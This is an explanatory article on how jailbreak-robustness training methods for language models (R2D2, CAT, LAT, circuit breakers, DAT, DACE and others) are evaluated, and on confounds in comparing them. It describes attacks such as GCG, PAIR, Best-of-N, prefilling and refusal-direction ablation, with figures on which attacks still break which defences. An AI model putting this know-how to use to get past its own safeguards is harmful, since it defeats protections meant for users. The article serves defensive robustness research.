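# Confounds in Comparing Adversarial and Robustness Training Methods for Language Models

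## Jailbreaks, robustness training and what makes a comparison confounded

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers who turn such a model into a chat assistant usually add safety training. They fine-tune it on examples or ratings that favour declining certain requests, such as requests for help with malware or fraud, until the model recognises and refuses them. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its developer trained it to refuse. It may be a string of odd characters that an optimiser found, a harmless-looking rewording, or the same request sent repeatedly until the model complies.

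Robustness training is further training meant to make jailbreaks harder to find. Researchers have proposed many methods since 2024. Some train the model against simulated attacks, and others change how it represents harmful content internally. Papers usually rank these methods by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful response. A lower ASR can result from a better method, but also from a base model that was safer to begin with, a weaker attack or a narrower definition of harm.

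### How an evaluation works

An evaluation starts from a list of behaviours, each a single harmful request. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510, 400 of them text-only, written with guidance from the usage policies of four AI companies. For each behaviour, an attack searches for an input that makes the target model comply. Three attacks recur in this literature: GCG uses the model's gradients to choose tokens, PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request, and Best-of-N samples responses to many randomly altered versions of it. The attack budget limits the optimisation steps, queries, sampled responses or compute an attack may use on each behaviour. A judge (a person, a classifier or a prompted language model) then decides whether the target model's response is harmful.

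Each step of an evaluation involves choices that can affect the measured ASR. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length of each response at 512 tokens because they had found that length could shift ASR by up to 30% under older judging methods. They also had models always choose the likeliest next token. HarmBench counts a response as harmful if the model clearly tries to comply, even when the code it writes has errors, because the benchmark is meant to measure refusal rather than skill. Judging responses by whether they give usable help would produce a different ASR for the same responses.

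The definition of ASR can be written so that these choices stay visible. Let $q_1, \dots, q_n$ be the behaviours and $\theta$ the weights of the model. Attack $A$, with budget $B$, submits $K_i$ responses $y_{i1}, y_{i2}, \dots$ for behaviour $q_i$ to the judge $J$, which returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Then, adapting the notation of Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*,

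$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta, A, B, J) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{t \le K_i} J(q_i, y_{it}).$$

When $K_i = 1$, the evaluation is single-trial and the judge receives one final response. When $K_i > 1$, it is many-trial, and the attack counts as a success if any response is harmful.

The attack success rate (ASR) here is averaged over behaviours, so an attack that breaks 30 out of 100 has an ASR of 30%, whether it needed one response for each or a thousand. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three quantities that papers call ASR: the average over attempts, the share of behaviours for which any of N attempts works, and the share for which any of several attack variants works. If exactly one attempt in ten works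 on every behaviour, averaging over attempts gives 10%, while counting any success among the ten gives 100%.

The model's weights are only one of four things that determine the attack success rate (ASR), and the other three can matter more. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 behaviours. Translating requests into languages with little training data gave a mean ASR of 96.0% when the judge only checked that refusal phrases were absent, but 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the response was. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses that the researchers reviewed had only translated the request back into English. On the same model, a rewriting attack led a fictional-scenario attack by 32 percentage points, then trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed the budget of responses each could use and how the rewriting attack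 arranged its search. They ran the experiment once, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

A comparison also needs to specify the model's system prompt and chat template (the formatting around a user's message). Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, cite earlier experiments in which these materially changed ASR. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran GCG against one Llama model in several plausible set-ups. ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% without a system prompt.

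### Adversarial training, from images to language

The idea behind many robustness methods comes from image classification, where changes to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the task of resisting such changes as a min-max problem:

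$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\, \ell\bigl(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label, $f_{\theta}$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong its answer is, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the data, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may add. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice the algorithm takes several gradient steps that raise the loss, moves the perturbation back into $\mathcal{S}$ if it leaves, and then updates the weights on the altered image. If the loss were small for everything in $\mathcal{S}$, no permitted attack could fool the classifier. Real training only approximates the inner maximum, so the guarantee is also approximate.

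For colour images, a common $\mathcal{S}$ lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, written 8/255. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against seven-step attacks within that bound. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack within the same bound. The second figure is low but easy to interpret, because training and testing used the same $\mathcal{S}$ and the label determines whether an attack succeeded. Another laboratory that reports accuracy at 8/255 on the same images has tested its network on an equally difficult problem. Even so, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) counts over 50 defences from leading venues that later attacks broke.

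The same formula applies to language models, but its terms are less strictly defined. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, let $x$ be a prompt and use a loss that is high when the model favours a harmful response over a refusal. A classifier should keep its answer when the input changes slightly, whereas a chat model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt, so a jailbreak need not stay close to any original input. Training still has to search some set, and researchers choose one they can search with gradients, such as shifts of the token embeddings, the vectors that represent text to the model. Hu and colleagues set the radius of that set to infinity and limited the attack only by its number of iterations, which left them fewer settings to tune. That is a reasonable engineering choice, but it doesn't give outsiders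 a level of difficulty to test against, as 8/255 does. Attacks at test time search over text, which is a different space from the one covered in training.

It can also be unclear whether an attack has succeeded. Schwinn and colleagues note that human raters disagree about what is harmful, that some responses comply but are entirely wrong, and that no standard distance measure captures a change of meaning. Developers also forbid different things. HarmBench includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which some developers never trained their models to refuse, so a model can score badly on them because its developer has a different policy.

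Beyer and colleagues conclude that the field has no agreed measure of how difficult a model is to break. Researchers rank models by how well they withstand a suite of existing attacks, so the ranking depends on which attacks are in the suite. Language research also lacks a sanity check that image research has. An attacker who can alter an image without limit must succeed, if only by swapping in a different picture, so if a defence survives such an attacker, the evaluation is faulty. Automated text attacks are not guaranteed to succeed, and when Schwinn and colleagues wrote in 2025, these attacks typically fell well short of a 100% success rate even against undefended models. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak.

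### What a confound is

A confound is a difference between two evaluations, other than the training method, that can explain the difference in results. In a hypothetical example, one team applies method A to a base model (the model before robustness training) and reduces its attack success rate (ASR) from 80% to 20%. Another team applies method B to a base model with an ASR of 25% and reduces it to 12%. Team A's judge counts every response that isn't a refusal as harmful, while team B's judge counts only responses that give usable help. B looks better in a survey that lists only the final ASRs, but the different base models and judges could explain the gap.

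Those two figures don't support that reading. Method A removed three quarters of the successful attacks and method B about half, but comparing relative reductions doesn't solve the problem, because the behaviours that attacks can still elicit from a well-defended model may be the hardest to prevent. Judge errors also distort the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems with the same true attack success rate of 0.50 have average measured rates of 0.46 and 0.60, only because a judge with 80% accuracy on both makes different kinds of mistake on each. Separating the methods' effects from differences in base model and judge would require applying both methods to both base models and scoring all the responses with the same judge.

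Along with HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, which trains a model against a constantly updated pool of GCG attacks. Their R2D2 model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 5.9% under GCG, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version. But they built it from Mistral 7B, so its base weights and the rest of its training also differed from Llama 2's. They named Zephyr 7B, which is also based on Mistral, as the natural comparison, and R2D2 had a lower ASR than Zephyr on every attack. The choice of attack also mattered, since R2D2 had trained on GCG. Across a larger set of attacks, both Llama 2 models had a lower average ASR than R2D2. Beyer and colleagues later described R2D2 as still susceptible to PAIR, which works quite differently from GCG.

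### Three claims that need different controls

An attack success rate (ASR) describes particular responses and a particular judge's verdicts on them, but readers usually want to draw broader conclusions. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those percentages describe the participants. Calling the new treatment superior requires an inference about other patients and a judgement that three-year survival is what matters. If the trial had compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, adding more patients would not have made the comparison valid. Papers on robustness training draw three kinds of conclusions, and it is easy to move from one to another without noticing.

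The most modest claim is that one trained model is safer than another. Supporting it requires the same behaviours, attacks, budgets and judge for both models, enough behaviours to rule out luck, and some check that the judge is equally reliable on both. The base models may differ, because someone choosing a model to deploy cares how it behaves, not why. For this claim, R2D2's attack success rate of 5.9%, against 31.8% for Llama 2, is good evidence about resistance to GCG. However, a model that refuses everything would score 0%, so the comparison also has to count refusals of harmless requests.

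A claim that a method is better in general covers what happens when others repeat the training with a different base model and different random seeds. One trained model shows only one possible result. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) argue in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that showing that one algorithm outperforms another ideally takes repeated runs of the whole pipeline, including the search for good training settings. In their five case studies, the variation from data sampling and arbitrary choices was about as large as the typical published improvement. They studied image, text-classification and protein-binding models much smaller than today's chat assistants, so the size of the effect may be different for chat assistants, but the argument for repetition does not depend on it. For robustness training, this means applying the competing methods to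 the same base models, preferably several, with comparable compute and tuning effort and more than one training run each.

A paper may also claim that one component causes the gain, which requires an experiment that changes only that component. Hu and colleagues propose distributional adversarial training (DAT), which takes an existing method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), and adds new prompts from a diffusion language model, which can generate prompts to fit a given response. They made the same adjustments to the loss in both methods, matched the number of weight updates and the optimiser settings, and tuned the training settings on CAT before using them for DAT, which if anything favours CAT. A gap between the two therefore suggests that the new prompts make the difference. The comparison doesn't show which property of the prompts is responsible, because their source, number and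 selection all changed together. The pipeline sampled 1,000 candidates per behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best. Hu and colleagues ran separate experiments on dataset size and filtering.

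## How the competing training methods work

Most of these methods fine-tune a chat model on two sets of data. One contains harmful requests, which the model learns to refuse even under a simulated attack. The other, called the retain set, contains ordinary conversations that preserve the model's helpfulness. The methods differ mainly in whether the simulated attack alters the request's text, its embeddings, or the model's activations, which are the vectors that pass between its layers. Representation rerouting instead changes the model's activations on harmful text, without simulating an attack.

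In the formulas below, $x$ is a harmful request, $y_h$ is a harmful response to it, and $y_r$ is a refusal. A model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to $x$ with probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$.

### R2D2: training on token attacks

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) trains on actual text attacks, which are slow to build. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor to build one GCG attack against a 7-billion-parameter model, so building a new one for every training example was impractical. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 unfinished attacks, each paired with a harmful response it is meant to elicit. At each of 500 training steps, it draws eight attacks from the pool, improves them with five GCG steps against the current model and then updates the model on the results. Every 50 steps, it resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

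If $\hat{x}$ is the attacked request, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(y_h \mid \hat{x})\bigr)}_{\text{away}} \;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(y_r \mid \hat{x})}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

The away term falls as the harmful response becomes less likely, and the toward term falls as the refusal becomes more likely. R2D2 uses the same refusal for every attack. The retain term is the ordinary next-token loss on UltraChat, a large collection of instructional conversations. The full run took 16 hours on eight A100s.

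Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can give broad robustness, though they reported smaller gains against attacks unlike GCG. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) later found a wider gap in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, where R2D2 had an ASR of 7.8% under GCG, but 59.9% under PAIR and 46.9% under prefilling, an attack that supplies the opening of the model's answer. The two groups' results also imply different losses in general ability. Both gave R2D2 a score of 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. For the comparison model, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, Mazeika and colleagues reported 6.5 and Zou and colleagues 7.6, so the apparent loss is either 0.5 points or 1.6.

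### CAT: shifting the embeddings

GCG is slow because tokens are discrete. A gradient can suggest which token to swap, but the attack still has to test many candidates. Embeddings can move by any amount in any direction, so a few ordinary gradient steps find a strong perturbation. Xhonneux and colleagues built continuous adversarial training (CAT) on this in 2024. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write its objective as

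$$\min_\theta\; -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y_h \mid E(x)+\delta^*)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \log p_\theta(y_h \mid E(x)+\delta).$$

Here $E(x)$ is the sequence of token embeddings for the request, and $\delta_i$ is the shift applied to the $i$-th embedding. The algorithm first searches for the shift $\delta^*$ that makes the harmful response most likely. It then updates the model's weights so that, under that shift, the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful response less likely. The logarithm of the ratio is the toward term minus the away term, and the weight $\alpha$ balances both terms against the retain set.

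CAT trains models on inputs that no user could type, so its protection against typed jailbreaks has to be tested. Hu and colleagues report that the first test, by Xhonneux and colleagues, showed considerably better robustness to text attacks, with training orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier methods.

CAT's and R2D2's away terms both penalize the probability $p$ of the harmful response, but they differ when that response is already unlikely. R2D2's term, $-\log(1-p)$, can't go below zero, and its slope with respect to $\log p$ is $p/(1-p)$, which approaches zero as the response becomes less likely. At $p = 0.01$ the slope is about 0.01. CAT's term is $\log p$ itself, which has a slope of 1 everywhere and no lower limit. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by making harmful responses even less likely, well past the point where it matters to a user, while only the retain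 term preserves the model's other behavior. Xhonneux and colleagues addressed this by adding cut-offs beyond which a term stops counting toward the loss.

Later papers changed these details, so "CAT" in a results table can refer to different versions of the method. Fu and Wang loosen the cut-offs and limit each embedding's shift to a radius of 0.05. Hu and colleagues remove the cut-offs and, in effect, the radius. They replace the retain term with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. Their inner search makes the harmful response more likely and the refusal less likely. These are all reasonable choices, but a method that beats one version of CAT may not beat another.

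### LAT: shifting the activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the perturbation deeper into the network. Split the model into a first part $f$, which turns text into activations, and a second part $g$, which turns activations into output probabilities. In the targeted form, the attacker looks for a small change to the activations that produces the harmful response:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \ell\bigl(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y_h\bigr), \qquad \min_\theta\; \ell\bigl(g(f(x)+\delta^*),\, y_r\bigr).$$

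The loss $\ell$ is low when the model favours the response named in its second argument. Casper and colleagues had proposed an untargeted version earlier in 2024, in which the attacker only tries to make the desired response less likely and can succeed by making the model produce nonsense. A targeted attacker has to find activations that lead to harmful text, so training concentrates on preventing that text. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, found that the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one under some attacks and much worse under others.

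Perturbing deeper layers may help because activations in the middle of a network seem to represent concepts more than particular words, so one shift there might have the same effect as many differently worded jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, at four evenly spaced layers, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each. They perturb only the positions of the request because the attacker and the model train on different responses, so changes at the response positions would not carry over from one to the other.

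Mistral 7B generated the harmful requests, which were modelled on AdvBench, an earlier set of harmful instructions. Zephyr 7B then generated harmful answers to them, and Llama 2 7B Chat generated refusals. The retain set was UltraChat. The Llama 2 runs trained on it directly, while the Llama 3 runs used a KL penalty, which generally worked better in those runs.

The model that later papers call "LAT" combines refusal training (with away and toward terms), an embedding attack like CAT's, and the activation attack. Sheshadri and colleagues reported the following success rates on Llama 3 8B, averaged over three training runs.

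| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With both adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

Refusal training without any adversary accounts for most of the improvement under GCG and prefilling, but PAIR attacks succeeded more often after it than before. Adding the adversaries seems to help most against PAIR. The Llama 3 experiment has no version with the embedding attack alone, so it doesn't isolate the gain from perturbing activations. The main claim is about Llama 2, where the full recipe matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure with over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

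Two later papers qualify this success. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, trained Llama 2 7B with untargeted LAT and compared its activations on harmful and harmless requests. Two directions explained about 74% of the variance in the differences, compared with about 54% in the original chat model and 49% in a model trained with embedding perturbations. After they deleted each model's own refusal direction from its activations, the LAT model refused 17% of harmful requests, the original 20% and the embedding-trained model 38%. The gap between the first two is within the margin of error, but LAT clearly did worse than embedding training. Unlike a jailbreak prompt, this attack requires access to the model's internals.

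Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, ran targeted LAT on Llama 3 8B and scored the model's responses for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The average score under GCG attacks fell from 29.8 to 4.5, but the average under an attack that disguises requests as coding tasks fell only from 22.3 to 19.2.

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), also from 2024, calculates a perturbation instead of searching for one. It relies on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that chat models encode refusal largely along a single direction in activation space. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the method subtracts the average activation on harmful prompts from the average on harmless ones. Adding this difference causes the later layers to process a harmful request as if it were harmless, and the model learns to refuse anyway. Finding the attack takes little compute because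 it needs no gradient steps, but the method only simulates attacks that work by suppressing refusal.

### Representation rerouting: changing harmful activations

Zou and colleagues start from the observation that many different jailbreaks lead to similar harmful text. If training could disrupt the activations behind that text, it would not need to anticipate the attack. Their method, representation rerouting, is the main technique in a family that they call circuit breakers. It uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other learns through LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices added to the frozen weights. Let $h_0(x)$ and $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations of the frozen and trained copies on the same text. The two losses are

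$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h_0(x_s)\cdot h_\theta(x_s)}{\lVert h_0(x_s)\rVert\,\lVert h_\theta(x_s)\rVert}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_0(x_r) - h_\theta(x_r)\rVert_2,$$

where $x_s$ is harmful text and $x_r$ comes from the retain set. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two activations, which starts at 1 because the copies begin identical. Training lowers it until the new activation is at right angles to the old one. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so the loss gives no reward for going further. On the retain set, the second loss keeps the activations where they were.

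The balance between the two losses shifts during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Bigl(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Bigr)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

The rerouting loss starts with all the weight, and by the last step the two losses are weighted equally. Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps with a batch size of 16, which took 20 minutes on one A100. They applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters in all the linear modules of layers 0 through 20. Layers after 20 needed no adapters because they can't influence activations at layer 20.

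Zou and colleagues used an uncensored language model to generate the harmful training set, which pairs short requests with harmful answers. They removed examples whose wording was too close to HarmBench's standard behaviours. Their retain set combines UltraChat with XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful, and for Llama 3 they added examples of correct refusals.

#### The ablations

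Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so when an example in the harmful training set includes the request, the model's activations may reflect its readiness to refuse rather than the processes that produce harmful text. Zou and colleagues therefore added examples that contain the harmful answer without the request. On Llama 3 8B, this reduced the average attack success rate over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5% and left general ability about the same.

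Including refusal examples in the retain set has the opposite effect, raising ASR from 0.6% to 2.5%. Zou and colleagues kept them because the MT-Bench score was lower without them. A team that chose its recipe by ASR alone would have left them out and reported a stronger defence with the same central idea.

How the loss functions compare depends on the base model. One alternative to the cosine loss, taken from the unlearning method RMU, pushes harmful activations towards a fixed random direction. It failed to converge on Llama 3. On Mistral 7B, it had a lower average ASR than the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%) but also a lower MT-Bench score (7.1 against 7.5). The cosine loss is a sensible compromise across the two models.

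Zou and colleagues also split the harmful data into six categories and trained a model on each. Each model resisted attacks best in the category it was trained on, and training on broad categories such as illegal activities protected better against other kinds of harm than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. So the method needs examples of the relevant harms, even though it doesn't need examples of attacks. That weakens the case for calling it independent of its training data, at least on Llama 3. The Mistral version was less sensitive to the choice of category.

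#### First results and a simpler alternative

Across ten test conditions, including requests with no attack, rerouting cut average ASR from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B Instruct and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B Instruct, while scores on capability tests fell by less than 1%. R2D2 had a higher average ASR of 31.7%, but under GCG its ASR was 7.8%, compared with 11.2% for the rerouted Mistral model. The two methods also started from different models, since R2D2 was trained from a version of Mistral that had no chat training. Hu and colleagues later broke the rerouted Llama 3 model on 56% of behaviours with Best-of-N, although GCG broke it on only 3%.

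Zou and colleagues also trained a small classifier, or probe, to read the activations of the unmodified model. It was trained on the same harmful and retain data, and it replaced the answer with a refusal if any token looked harmful. They set its threshold so that it interfered with ordinary requests about as often as the rerouted model did. Averaged over five conditions, the better probe reduced Mistral's ASR from 80.6% to 14.3%, compared with 11.2% for rerouting. On Llama 3, the probe reduced it from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. Much of the benefit may therefore come from checking activations throughout the answer, with rerouting adding less. However, the attacks were not designed to fool the probe, so these results probably overstate its robustness.

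### Why rerouted models produce incoherent text

R2D2, CAT and LAT all include a toward term, which trains the model to refuse attacked requests. The rerouting loss has no such term, so it pushes harmful activations away from their original direction without specifying a new one. The layers above layer 20 keep their original weights and tend to produce meaningless text, because the activations they receive are unlike those they learned to process.

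Measurements by Zou and colleagues fit this account. They forced the models to begin a harmful answer and compared the activations of the original and rerouted copies token by token. From layer 10 onwards, the cosine similarity between the copies fell sharply while the models were still reading the forced opening. The activations also often became much larger, although no loss rewarded this. When they disguised a key word in the opening, the Mistral version began to answer, and its activations changed during generation instead. Zou and colleagues say this is common under attack, with the model starting on harmful content and then switching to meaningless output before it reveals anything useful.

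A rerouted model can still refuse politely, because the refusal examples in the retain set preserve its original response to plain harmful requests. Its output becomes incoherent when an attack gets past that response, and a judge that looks for refusal phrases will count the gibberish as a successful attack. When Zou and colleagues tested harmless requests, they counted refusal phrases for the original models, but for the rerouted models they also used perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, to catch incoherent answers. They suggested rerouting harmful activations towards a refusal or an end-of-text marker, but left that to future work.

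### Wider sets of attacks: MixAT and DAT

CAT and LAT search thoroughly for attacks near each training request, but they use a fixed list of requests. A model might learn to resist every small perturbation of a request and still comply when someone rephrases it in the past tense or translates it. Two newer methods try to cover a wider range of requests.

MixAT (2025) trains on text jailbreaks and embedding shifts together. Text attacks resemble what users can send, and embedding attacks take little enough compute to search well, so the combination should cover weaknesses that either alone would miss. Its variant MixAT-GCG includes GCG among the text attacks. Hu and colleagues tested published MixAT-GCG adapters for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B and found them strong against GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, but prompts from a diffusion language model still succeeded on at least 75% of behaviours for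 each.

Distributional adversarial training (DAT) uses such prompts for training. A diffusion language model learns prompts and responses jointly, so it can hold a harmful response fixed and fill in prompts that would plausibly precede it. DAT then applies CAT to them:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y_h,\; x \sim p_{\text{diff}}(x \mid y_h)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta}\; \log p_\theta(y_h \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x+\delta)\Bigr] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

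The inner part consists of CAT's away and toward terms, where $x + \delta$ is the shifted embeddings. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL penalty on UltraChat. In the min-max formula from image classification, earlier methods improved the maximum over perturbations, while DAT improves the average over data.

Hu and colleagues support this with a theorem. Let $M$ be a limit on the size of the loss and $\varepsilon$ the average distance between the diffusion model's prompts and real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected loss on generated prompts then differs from the expected loss on real ones by at most $2M\varepsilon$. The proof is sound, but the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is small. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it is $2M$, which holds for any two averages of a loss between $-M$ and $M$. The theorem assumes that the diffusion model is close to real language. It also doesn't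 match the training procedure, which filters the prompts, so they are no longer a fair sample of what the diffusion model generates.

The experimental evidence for DAT is stronger. On Llama 3 8B, its best-of-all attack success rate was 36%, against 77% for MixAT-GCG, the next best method. But one of the five test attacks used diffusion prompts, the type DAT trains on, and that attack was also the most effective against the competing methods.

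### Regularised CAT

Fu and Wang ask why shifting embeddings should protect against attacks made of tokens. They analyse a much simpler system: a transformer with one linear attention layer that predicts a number from $N$ worked examples in its prompt. An attacker alters the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each, and training perturbs the embeddings by up to $\epsilon$. They prove that the error under attack is at most on the order of

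$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4} + \text{constant}.$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs along different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. For a given embedding matrix, a larger training radius $\epsilon$ lowers the limit, which may explain CAT's success. The limit grows when some singular values are very large or the smallest is close to zero.

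ER-CAT therefore adds a penalty for uneven singular values, $\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$, where $\bar\sigma$ is their mean. The theorem gives only limited support for using this penalty on chat models. It proves an upper limit on the error, which can fall without the actual error falling, and it concerns a linear model doing regression, which has no equivalent of a harmful request. The proof motivates the penalty, but experiments have to show whether it works.

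ER-CAT's results relative to CAT are mixed. On Vicuna 7B, ER-CAT raised answer quality (how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's) from 36.7% to 65.1%, but GCG's attack success rate also rose, from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama 2 7B, ER-CAT lowered GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 15.6% with almost no loss of quality. On Llama 3.1 8B, quality fell from 45.7% to 29.7%, and robustness to most attacks changed little.

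Besides adding the penalty, Fu and Wang lowered $\alpha$, the weight on the adversarial loss, from 0.5 for CAT to 0.1 for ER-CAT. A lower $\alpha$ should by itself make a model more helpful and somewhat easier to attack, which is the pattern on Vicuna. A run with $\alpha = 0.1$ and no penalty would separate the effects of the two changes, but the reported values of the penalty weight $\beta$ start at 0.2. Between 0.2 and 1.0, neither quality nor robustness follows a clear trend. Fu and Wang suggest that their optimiser's rescaling of gradients may hide the effect of $\beta$.

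### Target-free LAT

Chen and colleagues object that targeted LAT trains against one kind of failure at a time. Its attacker always aims for a prepared harmful answer, usually direct compliance, but real jailbreaks also get models to answer in character, in code or in another language. Their target-free version drops the prepared answer and searches for many different ways to change the model's behaviour at once.

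The attacker learns directions $v_1, \dots, v_K$. It adds each in turn to the activations at an early layer and records $c_k$, the resulting change at a deeper layer, averaged over a batch of harmful requests. It maximises the nuclear norm $\lVert C\rVert_*$ of the matrix $C$ whose columns are these changes, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The norm is higher when the changes are large and different from one another. If two directions each cause a change of length 1, the norm is about 1.41 when the changes are identical and 2 when they are at right angles. Because each $c_k$ is an average, a direction also has to affect different requests in a similar way to contribute much to the norm.

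This objective works without any reference to harm because the original model refuses harmful requests, so a large change in its behaviour tends to be a change away from refusing. Chen and colleagues checked this and found that the learned directions increasingly jailbroke the model as the search went on, while random directions rarely did.

The second stage trains LoRA adapters to make refusals likely under every learned direction. On harmless prompts, a KL penalty keeps the perturbed model's outputs close to those of the original, unperturbed model, so the model learns to ignore the directions on those prompts. The loss has a toward term but no away term. The harmful data come from AdvBench and from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal that also contains toxic prompts. The harmless data combine UltraChat with 1,000 borderline requests from OR-Bench, separate from those in the test.

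On Qwen2.5 7B, the method had the lowest harmfulness score of the five defences under all seven attacks. The gap was largest on the coding attack, where it scored 6.3 and the others scored 18.9 or more. On Llama 3 8B, it had the lowest score under six of the seven attacks.

Chen and colleagues credit the diversity of the directions rather than their number. They compared no adversary, a single targeted direction, the 64 most dissimilar of 512 learned directions, and all 512. The 64 did as well as the full set, so the other 448 seem to add little. The experiment supports using several directions over one targeted direction, but no run used 64 similar directions, so it doesn't show whether diversity is the reason.

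### Attacker-defender co-evolution

The most recent of these methods, *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), returns to attacks written in text. One language model, the attacker, rewrites requests to get past another, the defender, and both improve through reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model being trained generates several outputs, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The two models take turns, with one fixed while the other learns.

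A safety classifier scores the defender's answers. The defender earns reward for safe output, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker earns reward for the opposite outcomes. Half of the 30,000 starting requests are harmless, and on those the attacker wins by provoking an unnecessary refusal. These harmless requests take the place of a separate retain loss.

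Yu and colleagues identify two problems that can arise in such a contest. The attacker may keep reusing a few attacks that work, and the defender may lose its resistance to earlier ones. DACE addresses the first problem by sorting attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm by 10 styles and giving the attacker a bonus for filling neglected cells. The bonus is how much an attack increases the entropy (evenness) of the grid, divided by the largest increase possible at that moment. Without the division, the bonus would shrink towards zero as attacks accumulate.

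DACE stores successful attacks and replays them to counter forgetting. Each stored attack has a count of successes $s$ and failures $f$, and an estimated threat of $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. A new entry has one success and no failures, so its estimate is 0.67. Both counts shrink by 10% at the start of each round, so older evidence has less weight. If the defender then resists the attack once in each of the next two rounds, the estimate falls to 0.49 and then 0.38. DACE discards attacks with estimates below 0.45, but only once their counts add up to more than 2, so one lucky refusal would not be enough to remove the attack in this example.

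The bonus and replay appear to have separate effects. Without the bonus, the attacks covered only 34.7% of the grid. Without replay, they covered 99.1%, but early attacks succeeded 3.4 times as often against the final defender as with the full method.

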